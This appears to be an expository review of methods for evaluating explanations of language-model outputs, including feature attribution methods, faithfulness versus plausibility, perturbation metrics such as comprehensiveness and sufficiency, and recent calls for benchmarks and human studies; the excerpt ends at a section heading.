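# Evaluating explanations in natural language processing: open challenges and the calls for frameworks, explainable datasets and human studies

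## What counts as an explanation of a language model's output, and what makes one good

Explainable natural language processing (NLP) is the part of artificial intelligence research that tries to account for the outputs of systems that process or produce text. These systems may label a film review as positive or negative, check a claim against evidence, or answer a question. Most are now language models, which are neural networks trained on very large amounts of text. They calculate their outputs from millions or billions of numbers instead of following rules that a programmer wrote, and the outputs don't come with a usable reason. In fact-checking, for instance, people want to know how a model reached its verdict so they can decide whether to rely on it, as Sun notes in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026).

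Researchers have produced many methods for explaining a model's output, but they agree much less on how to tell a good explanation from a bad one. Sokol and Vogt (2024) note in *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* that there are many well-defined measures of a model's accuracy but no agreed criteria for judging its explanations.

### Four explanations of one output

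In *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?*, Huang, Mamidanna and colleagues (2023) gave ChatGPT a one-line film review: "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education." ChatGPT labelled it positive, with full confidence. An explanation of that label can take several forms.

| Form | Explanation of the label "positive" |
|---|---|
| Word scores | entertainment 0.75, education 0.75, offers 0.5, rare 0.5, all other words 0 |
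| Highlight | rare, entertainment, education |
| Free-text reason from a person | The reviewer finds the film both fun and instructive, and thinks few films manage that. |
| Self-explanation | This appears to be a positive review. The phrase "rare combination" suggests admiration for the film. |

Only the word scores are ChatGPT's real output; the other rows are illustrations. The self-explanation is modeled on a reply that Huang and colleagues recorded for a different review, in which ChatGPT picked out "gorgeously elaborate" and "expanded vision" as signs of admiration.

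Word scores, which researchers call feature attributions, give each word a number for its influence on the output. A highlight shows only the words that matter most, without the numbers. Free text can include considerations that aren't in the input, which makes it easier to read but harder to check. The person who wrote the reason in the table never saw the model at work, so the reason justifies the label but doesn't describe how the model arrived at it.

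A self-explanation is generated by the model itself, either after its answer or before it as written-out reasoning, often called chain-of-thought. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that it should not be read as a firsthand account of how the model reached its answer, because the model generates explanations by the same process as predictions, with no separate access to what happened inside. Asking for an explanation can also change the prediction.

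### Where word scores come from

ChatGPT wrote its scores directly as a list of numbers, but the older approach is to calculate them. The simplest calculation, occlusion, deletes one word and measures how much the model's output changes. Three other methods appear often in the literature.

LIME, which Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin introduced in *Why Should I Trust You?* (2016), makes many copies of the input with random words missing and records the model's output for each copy. It then fits a simple linear formula to those outputs, counting the copies closest to the original most heavily. Each word's weight in the formula is its score.

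*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) presents SHAP, which borrows a rule from game theory for dividing a payout among players. SHAP starts from the model's average output with no words known, reveals the words one at a time, and measures how much each one shifts the output. A word's score is its average shift over all possible orders.

Integrated gradients, from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, starts from a neutral baseline, such as a black image or, for text, a string of zeros in place of each word's numerical code. It moves in a straight line from that baseline to the real input and adds up the gradient, meaning the output's sensitivity to each input, along the way. For an input *x*, a baseline *x′* and a model *F*, the score of the *i*-th input number is

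$$(x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

and all the scores together add up to *F(x)* − *F(x′)*. The calculation needs access to the inside of the model, so Huang and colleagues could not run it on ChatGPT.

An invented example shows how much the choice of method matters. Suppose a model puts the probability of "positive" at 0.5 with no words, 0.3 for "not" alone, 0.1 for "bad" alone and 0.7 for "not bad". Deleting one word at a time from the full phrase gives "not" a score of 0.6 and "bad" a score of 0.4. SHAP instead averages each word's effect over both orders in which the words can be added. "Not" shifts the output by −0.2 when added first and +0.6 when added second, so it scores 0.2. "Bad" shifts it by −0.4 when added first and +0.4 when added second, so it scores zero. Both calculations are correct, but they define influence differently.

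Mathematical proofs have not settled which definition to prefer. Lundberg and Lee proved that only one set of scores of their general type satisfies three properties they consider desirable, and Sundararajan and colleagues proved a uniqueness result for integrated gradients. Yet the two approaches can disagree, as Sundararajan and colleagues show with a function that returns the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs rise from zero to 1 and 3, integrated gradients credits the whole change to the smaller input, while the game-theoretic rule splits the credit equally. They concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a taxonomy of such methods, lists further proofs in favour of integrated gradients and notes that each fixes the class of methods and the path in advance.

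### Faithfulness, plausibility and simulatability

The two qualities researchers most often want from an explanation, faithfulness and plausibility, are easy to confuse. Faithfulness is how accurately the explanation reflects what produced the model's output, and plausibility is how convincing people find it. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, complained that many papers measured one while implying they had measured the other.

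In *Challenges in Explanation Quality Evaluation*, Schuff, Adel and colleagues (2022) use a thought experiment to separate plausibility from faithfulness. Applied to the film review, it starts with a model that labels the review positive because of the words "rare", "entertainment" and "education", which the highlight in the table correctly shows. If another model gave the same label because the review contains no question mark, and the highlight stayed the same, a reader would find it just as convincing, but it would no longer describe what the model did. Because an explanation can lose faithfulness while remaining equally plausible, no single score can measure both.

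An explanation can also be implausible but faithful, and such explanations can be valuable. Ribeiro and colleagues trained a classifier to tell online posts about Christianity from posts about atheism, and it reached 94% accuracy on unseen posts. LIME attributed one of the classifier's decisions to words such as "Posting" and "Host", which have nothing to do with either subject. These words are absurd reasons for the decision, but the explanation was informative about the classifier, because "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those belonged to the atheism class. An evaluation that rewarded plausibility would have marked this explanation down even though it exposed the classifier's fault.

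Explanations are dangerous when they are plausible but unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing explanation, and mistakes the explanation for the model's actual reasoning.

Simulatability is how well someone who has seen explanations can predict what the model will output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (2020) divides it into two tasks. In forward simulation, people receive an input and an explanation and predict the output. In counterfactual simulation, they also see the output, and then predict what the model will do with an altered input, such as the film review with "entertainment" changed to "boredom". Both tasks require comparing people's accuracy with their accuracy before they saw any explanations, because most readers can guess the label of a film review without help.

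The relation between simulatability and faithfulness is less clear. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) uses simulatability to measure usefulness, but also repeats an earlier suggestion that it is a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model acting as judge. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) found that self-explanations raised other models' accuracy in predicting a model's behaviour by 3.8 to 10.8 percentage points, and treats this improvement as evidence of faithfulness. These gains show that the explanations carry information about behaviour. They seem to be weaker evidence about the model's process, since a correct summary of what a model tends to do can help a predictor without describing how the model does it.

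Helping people with a task is even weaker evidence that an explanation is true. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that explains a model's outputs by marking random content words whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would make better decisions by trusting the explanations that look sensible and distrusting the rest, even though every explanation would be false.

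### Why every test relies on a substitute

A very simple model is easy to explain because, as Lundberg and Lee observe, the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. Engineers who have a large network's files can inspect every number in its calculation, but that record doesn't give a reason in a form people can use. A shorter explanation has to leave things out, and nobody has a list of the true reasons to check it against.

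People cannot judge faithfulness themselves either. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that if they understood the model well enough to do so, they would not need the explanation. The same objection rules out checking faithfulness against human-written reasons. Those reasons describe how a person would decide, but an explanation has to account for the model's mistakes as well as its correct outputs.

Researchers therefore infer faithfulness from indirect tests. They delete the words that an explanation marks as important and check whether the output changes, or they compare explanations of similar inputs. Each inference needs an assumption, and Jacovi and Goldberg found three behind the tests of their day: that models making the same predictions reason in the same way, that a model making similar decisions on similar inputs reasons similarly, and that the parts of an input contribute independently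 of one another. The phrase "not bad" violates the third assumption because "not" reverses the meaning of "bad". Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that all three fail for today's language models, which may answer differently on repeated runs, change their output when a comma is missing, or still predict a sentiment after every word expressing it has been removed.

A bad test result is also hard to interpret. Sundararajan and colleagues report that they could think of no empirical test that separates a bad explanation method from a misbehaving model or a side effect of altering the input. One way around this is to train a model on data that force it to use a known clue, then check whether the explanation finds that clue. This supplies a true reason, but only for the artificial case. Sun concludes that the existing substitutes may capture different aspects of faithfulness, and that verdicts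 can vary with the task and the model. Jacovi and Goldberg advised asking how faithful a method is for a given model, task and kind of input, rather than whether it is faithful or not, since any approximation will fail somewhere.

### Three levels of evaluation

*Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning* (Doshi-Velez and Kim, 2017) proposed the most widely used classification of these tests, which sorts them by how much they involve people.

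The most demanding level of evaluation, called application-grounded, has real users do their real task. In *Explainability and Hate Speech*, Calabrese, Neves and colleagues (2024) ran such an experiment with social media moderators. Structured explanations cut the moderators' decision time by 7.4%. Generic explanations made no difference, and the moderators often ignored them.

Human-grounded evaluation tests explanations with people on a simplified task, so researchers can recruit members of the public instead of experts. The simulation experiments in *Evaluating Explainable AI* are an example. LIME helped people predict a model's behaviour on tabular data, but on text no method clearly improved both forward and counterfactual simulation. People's ratings of an explanation's quality also did not predict whether it would help them in the counterfactual task.

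Functionally-grounded evaluation uses a formal measure as a proxy for explanation quality, without human participants. For example, Huang and colleagues deleted the words that ChatGPT had scored highly and measured the effect on its predictions. ChatGPT's own scores did about as well as those from occlusion and LIME, though they differed greatly from them.

Doshi-Velez and Kim wanted the levels of evaluation to inform one another, with earlier experiments on people justifying the use of automatic measures. That is in tension with Jacovi and Goldberg's rule that human judgement has no part in testing faithfulness. The conflict largely disappears if people are used to test usefulness and faithfulness is tested on the model. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey, in effect adopts this division, reserving evaluation without people for how well an explanation reflects the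 model. It also reports that NLP researchers rarely run studies on real tasks, because they take a long time and apply to one use. This shortage matters because realistic studies can give very different results from simplified ones, according to evidence cited by Sokol and Vogt.

### Why results from images do not carry over to text

Much early testing of explanations used pictures. Researchers altered the pixels with the highest scores in an explanation and measured how far the model's output fell. Pixels can be altered slightly and still form a picture, but words can't be changed by degrees in the same way. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025), a thesis on vision models, gradually reduced pixel intensity in its image tests but had to remove whole words when it turned to language.

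Removing a word can change what a sentence means. *Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning Models in Natural Language Processing* (2019) gives the example of a deleted negation that reverses the sentiment. Removing a word can also make the sentence ungrammatical. *Considering Likelihood in NLP Classification Explanations with Occlusion and Language Modeling* (Harbecke and Alt, 2020) describes a hypothetical model that treats ungrammatical text as negative. Deleting "masterpiece" from "It's a masterpiece." leaves "It's a .", and the prediction flips because the text is no longer grammatical. Deletion would then make many words in a positive review look important, but hardly any in a negative one, whatever the words meant. Integrated gradients has a related problem because the points between its baseline and a real sentence don't correspond to any text.

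The difference is one of degree, since Sundararajan and colleagues also worried about unnatural inputs in image tests. But such inputs cause new problems with conversational models. Huang and colleagues found that ChatGPT sometimes refused to label reviews with words missing, so they had to instruct it to guess.

To fix this, Harbecke and Alt had a language model fill each gap with likely words, such as "classic" or "failure" for "masterpiece", and averaged the results. On film reviews, the new scores correlated only moderately with those from plain deletion (0.52) and less with those from integrated gradients (0.35). On a task about grammatical correctness, the correlations were 0.25 and 0.15. The way a word is removed therefore changes the explanation a good deal, and Harbecke and Alt acknowledged that no general evaluation existed to show which version was right. Removing larger units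 distorts the text less. In *On the Granularity of Explanations in Model Agnostic NLP Interpretability* (2020), deleting a whole sentence moved texts about half as far from normal text, by one numerical measure, as deleting the same number of words at random. This helps with long documents but not with one-line film reviews, which have only one sentence to delete.

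## Who is asking for better evaluation, and what they ask for

Since 2023, researchers in many fields, people who build language systems for companies, and NLP conferences have called for better evaluation of explanations. They agree that explanation methods are hard to compare, but disagree about whether one set of measures can serve every use and how much weight to give experiments with people.

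### The 2023 manifesto

The broadest list of requests comes from *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) 2.0* (Longo, Brcic and colleagues, 2023), a manifesto later published in a journal. It covers XAI as a whole, which includes explainable NLP. Its 19 authors, who work in computer science, philosophy, law and other subjects, describe 27 open problems in nine categories. Some concern new kinds of model, inconsistent terminology, or the link between explanations and trust. Three concern evaluation, and for these Longo and colleagues start from the premise that there is no gold standard for a good explanation.

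Longo and colleagues complain that researchers run too few studies with users. One survey they cite covered 127 works on counterfactual explanations, which show how an input would have to change to produce a different output. Only 36 of those works included an evaluation with people. Participants in user studies usually just receive explanations, and researchers rarely observe what they do with them. People also differ in what they already know and in how much mental effort an explanation requires of them, which makes comparisons harder. Longo and colleagues want machine learning researchers to work with psychologists, social scientists and specialists in human-computer interaction, who have experience running experiments on people. Together they would agree on a standard procedure for every stage of a study, from the hypothesis to the questionnaire and the analysis. They would then use the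 results to develop principles for designing explanations.

Longo and colleagues find that the field lacks a set of metrics that are "generally applicable across studies, contexts, and settings", though many metrics exist. They point to earlier works that collected these metrics, and to one that set out good practice for evaluating computer-generated text. Suppose one team deletes the highlighted words from film reviews and reports a large fall in the model's confidence, while another asks readers to rate the highlights and reports a high average. Both teams may call their method a success, but nobody can tell from the two numbers which method is better.

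Longo and colleagues name Quantus and CLEVR-XAI as good beginnings. Quantus is a software package with more than 30 metrics, and CLEVR-XAI is a dataset of questions about computer-generated pictures. A program creates each picture and question, so the designers know which objects the answer depends on and can check whether an explanation points to them. Longo and colleagues want researchers to extend such tools to more areas, "especially outside of computer vision". This is difficult for text because readers can reasonably disagree about which words make a film review positive, whereas a question about the colour of a cube has one relevant object.

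Longo and colleagues want more studies with people, but they also warn about problems with such studies. The participants often don't represent the general population, other teams may be unable to reproduce the results, and some researchers use unsuitable statistics. In their view, these problems leave no solid evidence that explanations are useful. They suggest stricter protocols and more open reporting. They also suggest "virtual participants", which are AI systems that simulate people with various backgrounds, and a collection of sample explanations that researchers could check new ones against.

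Stricter reporting is the most convincing of these remedies. Virtual participants would make study groups larger and more varied, but researchers would need studies with real nurses to establish that simulated ones misread explanations in the same way. Sample explanations would also have to be tested with people first, as Longo and colleagues acknowledge. Checking against these samples would favour explanations that resemble them, even when the model reached its output in some other way.

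### What people who build language systems want

The manifesto covers every kind of AI system. For language systems, Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people who use explanation methods in their work. They contacted 94 experts, of whom 14 showed interest, and found one more through a referral. The interviews took place by video between December 2023 and September 2024. They were semi-structured, meaning that everyone got the same questions but the interviewers could change the order or wording to suit the conversation. The participants came from nine countries, and their projects included detecting hate speech, matching CVs to jobs, and deciding whether to accept insurance claims.

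All 15 interviewees had used methods that alter the input and observe the output, chiefly LIME and SHAP. When asked, 11 said their methods were not sufficient for their goals. They most wanted explanations to be faithful and simple. One researcher wanted an explanation "that actually reflects what the model does", which is in effect the definition of faithfulness.

Dhaini and colleagues sorted the difficulties into ten challenges. Definitions and guidelines are vague, clients can't always follow explanations that make sense to engineers, and companies struggle to work out what laws such as the European Union's AI Act require. Explanation methods need a lot of memory and computing power, run too slowly for live systems, and become unworkable on very large models. Models simple enough to explain often perform worse. Some software libraries have no maintainers, and good explanations are harder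 to get in languages other than English or in subjects the user doesn't know.

The tenth challenge is evaluation. Some experts said the field has no agreed metrics, and others said they had no benchmarks for comparing explanations from different methods. They wanted to use human-written explanations as a standard of comparison, but these were often unavailable or expensive.

The interviewees also proposed seven solutions. Three are relevant to evaluation: benchmarks, datasets with human explanations, and software that covers more than classification. The other four, which have little direct bearing on it, are precise statements of what regulations require, faster methods, explanations suited to each group of users, and an open platform for explanation tools, modeled on Hugging Face, where developers share models and datasets. Dhaini and colleagues don't count how many people proposed each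 solution.

A benchmark is a standard task with fixed data and scoring that lets different teams compare their methods. The experts wanted benchmarks for specific tasks and domains, scored both with numbers and by qualitative judgement, whereas the manifesto calls for metrics that apply everywhere. Using the same metric on different data could partly meet both requests, since an insurer and a hospital would each have their own test but could understand each other's results. Where the two requests conflict, the experts' version seems safer. A method that is faithful on short reviews may fail on medical records, and an average over both would hide that failure from the hospital.

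Datasets with human explanations are more problematic. The experts wanted people to mark or write the reasons for each label, so that those reasons could serve as the ground truth for scoring a machine's explanations. But Jacovi and Goldberg had argued that human reasons can't be used to test faithfulness. Scoring against them would mainly measure plausibility, even though the experts put faithfulness first. It would still help with their complaint that clients can't follow explanations.

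The experts also wanted software that could explain tasks other than classification, such as text generation. According to Dhaini and colleagues, existing tools supply explanation methods only for a fixed set of classification tasks, in which the model chooses from a short list of labels. Most of the projects the experts described involved classification, which suits LIME and SHAP, so even people working where the tools fit best were mostly dissatisfied.

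### How much fifteen interviews can show

Interviews with 15 people can show that a problem exists and what it consists of, but not how common it is. Even in a random sample of that size, 11 dissatisfied people would be compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 45% and 92%, and this sample was not random. Dhaini and colleagues found participants through existing contacts, referrals and online searches, and most of the people they approached did not take part. Those who agreed may have had stronger opinions than those who didn't. The researchers warn against generalising from their percentages. They also report that the later interviews raised no new themes, which suggests that the list of challenges is fairly complete for people like these.

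The study is inconsistent about how many practitioners it interviewed. The sample description and the participant table list ten people from industry and five researchers, but the discussion of limitations lists nine practitioners and six people from research institutions. The difference may come from a data scientist at a start-up research laboratory, whom the table places in industry. This doesn't change the findings much, but the challenges and solutions come mainly from the industry interviews, so it is unclear how many people they are based on.

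The interviews are also not fully independent of the manifesto. Dhaini and colleagues read it before writing their questions, which they sent to participants in advance. They report that their findings agree with the manifesto about the lack of standard metrics, but some of that agreement may come from the questions. The interviews provide stronger evidence on points that are not among the manifesto's evaluation problems, such as abandoned software libraries and the shortage of human explanations.

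The answers describe practice up to 2024. Dhaini and colleagues expected people to rely less on LIME and SHAP as they adopted methods made for large language models, and planned further research on that change. Wider use of the newer methods would not by itself show that people are more satisfied with them.

### Beyond images and beyond classification

Longo and colleagues asked for evaluation tools outside computer vision. The experts whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed asked for software that produces explanations for tasks beyond classification, not for tests to judge those explanations.

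Elsewhere in the manifesto, Longo and colleagues observe that explanation methods have mostly dealt with classification and regression (predicting a number), and they conclude that generative models need completely new methods. They don't extend this point to evaluation. Neither group, then, explicitly asked for ways to evaluate explanations of generated text. What they did ask for still implies that need, because once a tool can explain a summary or a chatbot's reply, someone has to check whether its explanations are any good.

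### More studies with people, or fewer

The two papers seem to disagree about human studies. Dhaini and colleagues write that the literature stresses the need to address both the limitations of these studies and an "overemphasis" on them, and they cite the manifesto by Longo and colleagues in support. Longo and colleagues describe the limitations at length, but they complain that too few researchers test explanations on people. They come closest to the charge of overemphasis when they remark that tested sample explanations could reduce the overall need for human studies. The charge may come from Freiesleben and König, whom Dhaini and colleagues cite at the same point.

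In practice the gap is small, since Dhaini and colleagues also want benchmarking to include human evaluation and recommend extensive human studies. A field can have too few studies and still rely too heavily on weak ones. Ten more experiments with a handful of students and no comparison group would not strengthen the evidence. The more useful question is when people should enter an evaluation and what they should judge.

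### The Dagstuhl seminar's reusable experiments

Twenty researchers worked on that question from 30 March to 2 April 2025 at Dagstuhl Seminar 25142, one of a series of research meetings in Germany. Three of them, including the organiser Simone Stumpf, had helped write the manifesto. In *Explainability in Focus*, Stumpf, Teso and Daly report that the group wanted to produce reusable experiment designs. They name three challenges: balancing technical tests with human concerns, measuring each quality consistently, and fitting the criteria to the use.

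The seminar suggested that the field is far from a common vocabulary. Timo Speith, who also co-wrote the manifesto, presented early results from a review of 160 publications that proposed nearly 250 properties for evaluating explanations, often with overlapping names. Participants also differed on what an explanation is. Peter Clark of the Allen Institute for AI defined it as an argument for why a conclusion is valid, which need not reflect what the model did. He calls such an argument faithful if the model, when questioned, accepts each fact and each step in it. Elsewhere, the seminar's report uses "fidelity" for faithfulness in the usual sense, partly because the word "faithfulness" suggests belief or trust. An argument could be faithful in Clark's sense but lack fidelity, so a shared framework would first have to specify which of the two it measures.

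The group clearly stated that researchers should check an explanation's fidelity and stability (whether similar inputs get similar explanations) before asking people about its quality. This order prevents a convincing but false explanation from getting good ratings before anyone has compared it with the model. It also lets human studies focus on whether a sound explanation helps.

In human evaluation, Stumpf and colleagues separate what users think they understand from what they can show they understand. Someone may report full understanding of a system and then fail to predict its next output. Stumpf and colleagues also separate trust from reliance. Researchers can observe whether people follow a system's advice, but they have no distinct way to measure trust and must depend on what people report. The measures that matter depend on the use. An auditor who checks a system for unfairness needs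 faithful explanations and real understanding, while how well people perform when working with the system is irrelevant to the audit.

The group then sketched three experiments.

| Setting | Participants and task | What the groups see | Main measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour images | Medical experts correct a model that sorts tumours into five types | No explanation, or one of several types | Experts' accuracy with the model; the model's accuracy after retraining on their corrections |
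| Hiring | Applicants, hiring managers, job centre staff and watchdogs judge whether a screening system is fair | Six versions of the interface | Perceived fairness, satisfaction, understanding and trust, plus technical checks of the explanations |
| Intensive care | Nurses choose which patient gets a free bed | The system's ranking alone, or with one of two types of explanation | Correct choices; whether nurses follow good advice and reject bad advice |

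The intensive care design is the most detailed. Nurses first choose a patient without help, then see the system's ranking and may change their choice, so researchers can see when the advice changed a decision. Following correct advice counts as appropriate reliance, ignoring it as underreliance, and following wrong advice as overreliance. Measuring overreliance requires the system to be wrong sometimes, so the researchers set its accuracy at 80%. They avoided a lower figure because it might prejudice nurses against the system. For comparison, some nurses see the ranking without an explanation, so any benefit they get comes from the advice alone.

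These are plans without data, and the hiring plan is incomplete because its six interfaces combine three types of explanation with a second factor that it doesn't name. The tumour images are the kind of material that Longo and colleagues wanted to move beyond, although the other two designs include text in the form of CVs and patient records. In all three, the system sorts or ranks cases, and none involves explaining generated text. The seminar therefore responded more fully to the call for better human studies than to the call to go beyond classification.

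### What the ACL theme track asked for and published

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), which runs one of the main annual conferences on NLP, made explainability the special theme of its 2026 meeting. In its call for papers, ACL asked whether researchers could develop a unified framework for evaluating explanations across different kinds of model, and which metrics could reliably measure faithfulness and plausibility. Its other suggested questions were about using explanations to detect bias, finding errors in training data, and identifying the parts of a model that control its behaviour. None was specifically about user studies or datasets of human explanations, though the list was not meant to be exhaustive.

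The call describes faithfulness as "accuracy of the model's reasoning", which literally means how well the model reasons. But an explanation can faithfully report bad reasoning. Two teams who read the phrase differently could build metrics that reward opposite explanations, a small example of the problem the call was meant to address.

ACL (2026) received only 124 submissions to the theme track, about 1% of the conference's 12,148. It accepted 29 for the main conference and 27 for Findings, a companion publication for papers that narrowly miss the main programme or suit it less well. These figures don't include all the work on explanations, because the conference had a separate track for interpretability and analysis of models.

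The programme also covered the purpose of explanations. A panel that included Sameer Singh, one of LIME's inventors, compared academic and industry views on explaining large language models. Tania Lombrozo, a psychologist at Princeton University, gave a keynote on why people seek explanations. In the abstract published by ACL, she argues for starting with what explaining achieves, such as helping people learn and generalise, and using that to work out what makes an explanation satisfying. Applied to evaluation, her approach would favour choosing measures to fit a use, as the Dagstuhl group does, over relying on a universal score.

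Yusuke Yamauchi and Akiko Aizawa won the prize for the best theme paper with *Mapping the Circumplex of Affect*, according to *20 Papers by National Institute of Informatics Researchers Accepted at ACL 2026* (2026), an announcement from NII, a Japanese research institute. *Are Emotions Arranged in a Circle?* (2026), apparently an earlier version, starts from a psychological theory that places emotions around a circle, with similar ones close together. Yamauchi and Aizawa trained a model to arrange its internal representations of 12 emotions in the same pattern. The result bears on whether researchers can give a model an internal structure that people recognise, but it doesn't provide a way to tell good explanations from bad ones.

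Other papers at the conference addressed evaluation, though their proceedings entries don't show whether they belonged to the theme track. *Faithful Serum* (2026) used altered inputs to test the reasons that language models give for their decisions, found them often unfaithful, and proposed a way to make them more faithful without retraining the model. Zaman and Srivastava (2026), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, criticised a popular test in which researchers plant a hint in a question and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. They argue that an unmentioned hint doesn't by itself prove the reasoning unfaithful, and recommend using several kinds of test.

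*Believing without Seeing*, by He, Srinivasan and colleagues, studies systems that answer questions about pictures for people who can't see them, such as blind users. Explanations can persuade these users to accept wrong answers, so the paper proposes two scores for an explanation's quality, one of which measures how faithful it is to the picture. This is a third meaning of faithfulness, since an explanation can describe the picture accurately without revealing how the system used it. The three papers supply better tests for particular kinds of explanation, but the unified framework that ACL asked about would have to cover all of these kinds.

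### Checking old results at BlackboxNLP

BlackboxNLP, a workshop on analysing language models, announced a special track in its 2026 *Call for Papers* for short papers that reproduce established results. The track addresses whether published findings hold up, a problem that new metrics alone can't solve. The workshop gave two reasons for it: popular analysis methods can produce plausible-looking explanations even for networks with random settings, and some striking findings about older models such as BERT and GPT-2 may hold only for particular datasets or models.

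The problem with random networks is serious because such a network has learned nothing. Suppose a method highlights "entertainment" and "education" in the film review both when it explains a trained model and when it explains an untrained one. The highlights look sensible both times, but the untrained model has no learned reasoning for them to reflect. The method may be picking out words that would stand out in any network, and a researcher who tested only the trained model could not tell.

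BlackboxNLP therefore encouraged authors to include random baselines of this kind, to report the size of an effect as well as whether it exists, and to repeat experiments on other datasets and models. It acknowledged that such work is usually hard to publish, which helps explain why researchers seldom do it. The manifesto had criticized poor reproducibility and unsuitable statistics in studies with people. BlackboxNLP's track applies much the same standard to experiments on models, which researchers can repeat without recruiting participants.

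## Testing whether highlighted words drove the prediction

Highlighting words in an input implies that they drove the model's output. Researchers usually check this with a perturbation test, which changes the input and measures whether the output changes as expected. If the highlighted words mattered, removing them should lower the model's confidence in its answer, and keeping only those words should produce much the same answer.

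### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

The standard form of the test comes from DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, a benchmark for comparing highlights. It runs the model three times. The first run uses the full text *x* and records the probability *p* that the model gives to the label it chose. The second run uses the text with the highlight *r* deleted, and the third uses the highlight alone. Both of these record the probability of the same label. Two subtractions then give the scores:

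$$\text{comprehensiveness} = p(x) - p(x \setminus r)$$

$$\text{sufficiency} = p(x) - p(r)$$

In the earlier film review, "Offers that rare combination of entertainment and education", the highlighted words are "rare", "entertainment" and "education". Suppose a model gives "positive" a probability of 0.95 on the full review, 0.55 without the highlighted words, and 0.90 on those words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.95 − 0.55 = 0.40, and sufficiency is 0.95 − 0.90 = 0.05.

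High comprehensiveness is good because it means that removing the highlighted words lowered the model's confidence. Low sufficiency is good because it means the model stayed nearly as confident with only those words. Negative comprehensiveness means the model became more confident without the highlighted words, which suggests they did not drive its prediction. The two measures are easy to mix up. *Explanation Bias is a Product* (2025) prints the correct formulas but swaps the descriptions in its text, describing sufficiency as the effect of removing the highlighted words and comprehensiveness as the effect of removing everything else.

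The test needs both sufficiency and comprehensiveness scores. Suppose a review contains "superb" and "wonderful", and either word is enough for the model to call it positive. A highlight of "superb" alone gets an excellent sufficiency score, but its comprehensiveness is close to zero because "wonderful" still supports the label once "superb" is removed. The test also has to account for the highlight's length, since highlighting the whole review would do well on both measures without showing which words drove the prediction.

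To control for length, DeYoung and colleagues highlight the top-scoring 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words, measure each highlight, and average the results. If deleting each highlight from a 100-word review lowered the probability by 0.05, 0.15, 0.30, 0.45 and 0.55, respectively, the average comprehensiveness would be 0.30.

DeYoung and colleagues also assigned words random scores as a baseline. On film reviews, LIME's comprehensiveness was 0.187, against 0.058 for random scores, and its sufficiency was 0.093, against 0.330. Attention weights, the numbers that control how much a network draws on each word, did much worse on a fact-checking task. Their comprehensiveness was 0.037, against 0.034 for random scores, and the two sufficiency scores were identical.

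### Three assumptions behind the tests

Jacovi and Goldberg identified three assumptions behind tests of faithfulness, which they called the model, prediction and linearity assumptions. They did not endorse these assumptions, and counterexamples to each are easy to find.

Two models can make the same predictions for different reasons. Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, cite evidence that some film-review classifiers largely ignore the text when it contains a rating such as "7 / 10". On every review whose rating matches its prose, such a classifier would agree with one that reads the prose, but a faithful method should explain the two differently. The model assumption links the same predictions to the same reasoning, so it implies that a method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently when they always agree.

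The prediction assumption applies the same idea to one model's decisions on similar inputs. Adding "8 / 10" to a favourable review hardly changes the text and leaves the label positive, but the classifier that relies on ratings now bases that label on the rating. An explanation method that correctly moved its highlight from the prose to the rating would therefore fail a stability test.

Comprehensiveness and sufficiency rely most directly on the linearity assumption, that each part of the input contributes independently. The review with "superb" and "wonderful" violates this assumption because the effect of deleting one word depends on whether the other is still there. *Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) shows that no scores can satisfy one published metric in such a case. The metric requires each word's score to equal the effect of removing that word alone, which is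 0, but it also requires the two scores to sum to the effect of removing both, which is 1.

Large language models make an unchanged output harder to interpret. Herrewijnen and colleagues note that such a model may ignore the input and answer from what it learned in training. They accept that this can count against an explanation, since words the model ignored did not drive its answer. But the output also stays the same if the model used a highlighted word and another word could take its place. The test cannot distinguish this case, where the highlight is only incomplete, from the first, where it is wrong.

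### Text unlike anything in training

The main objection to perturbation tests is that text with words missing is unlike anything the model was trained on. Deleting a word, as in Harbecke and Alt's "It's a .", may lower the model's confidence because it damages the text rather than because the prediction depended on that word.

Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, think this objection needs a better argument. For a single trained model, they say, removing the words clearly caused the output to change. The problem is that people expect an explanation to reflect what the model learned from its data, but on text unlike that data, the output depends much more on the random numbers that training started from and on the designers' technical choices.

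Their example is a model that learns to judge single words from a sentiment dictionary. To test a word's importance, a researcher replaces it with a mask symbol. Every altered input is then just the mask symbol, which never occurred in the sentiment data. Suppose two training runs both give "superb" a 0.95 probability of being positive, but one gives the mask symbol 0.50 and the other 0.90. Masking "superb" would lower the probability by 0.45 in the first run and by 0.05 in the second, even though both had learned the same thing about the word.

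Hase and colleagues compared five ways of removing words: deleting them, replacing them with the mask symbol, setting their numerical codes to zero, stopping the network from attending to them, and averaging the model's predictions over likely substitutes. They removed words at random and treated a large fall in accuracy as a sign that the altered text was unfamiliar to the model. Mask symbols and blocked attention reduced accuracy the least. Averaging over substitutes, which resembles Harbecke and Alt's proposed remedy, was regularly more than ten percentage points worse than the best option. Unfamiliar text may not fully explain that gap, since a fluent substitute such as "failure" for "masterpiece" gives the model a good reason to change its answer.

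### Attempts to repair the test

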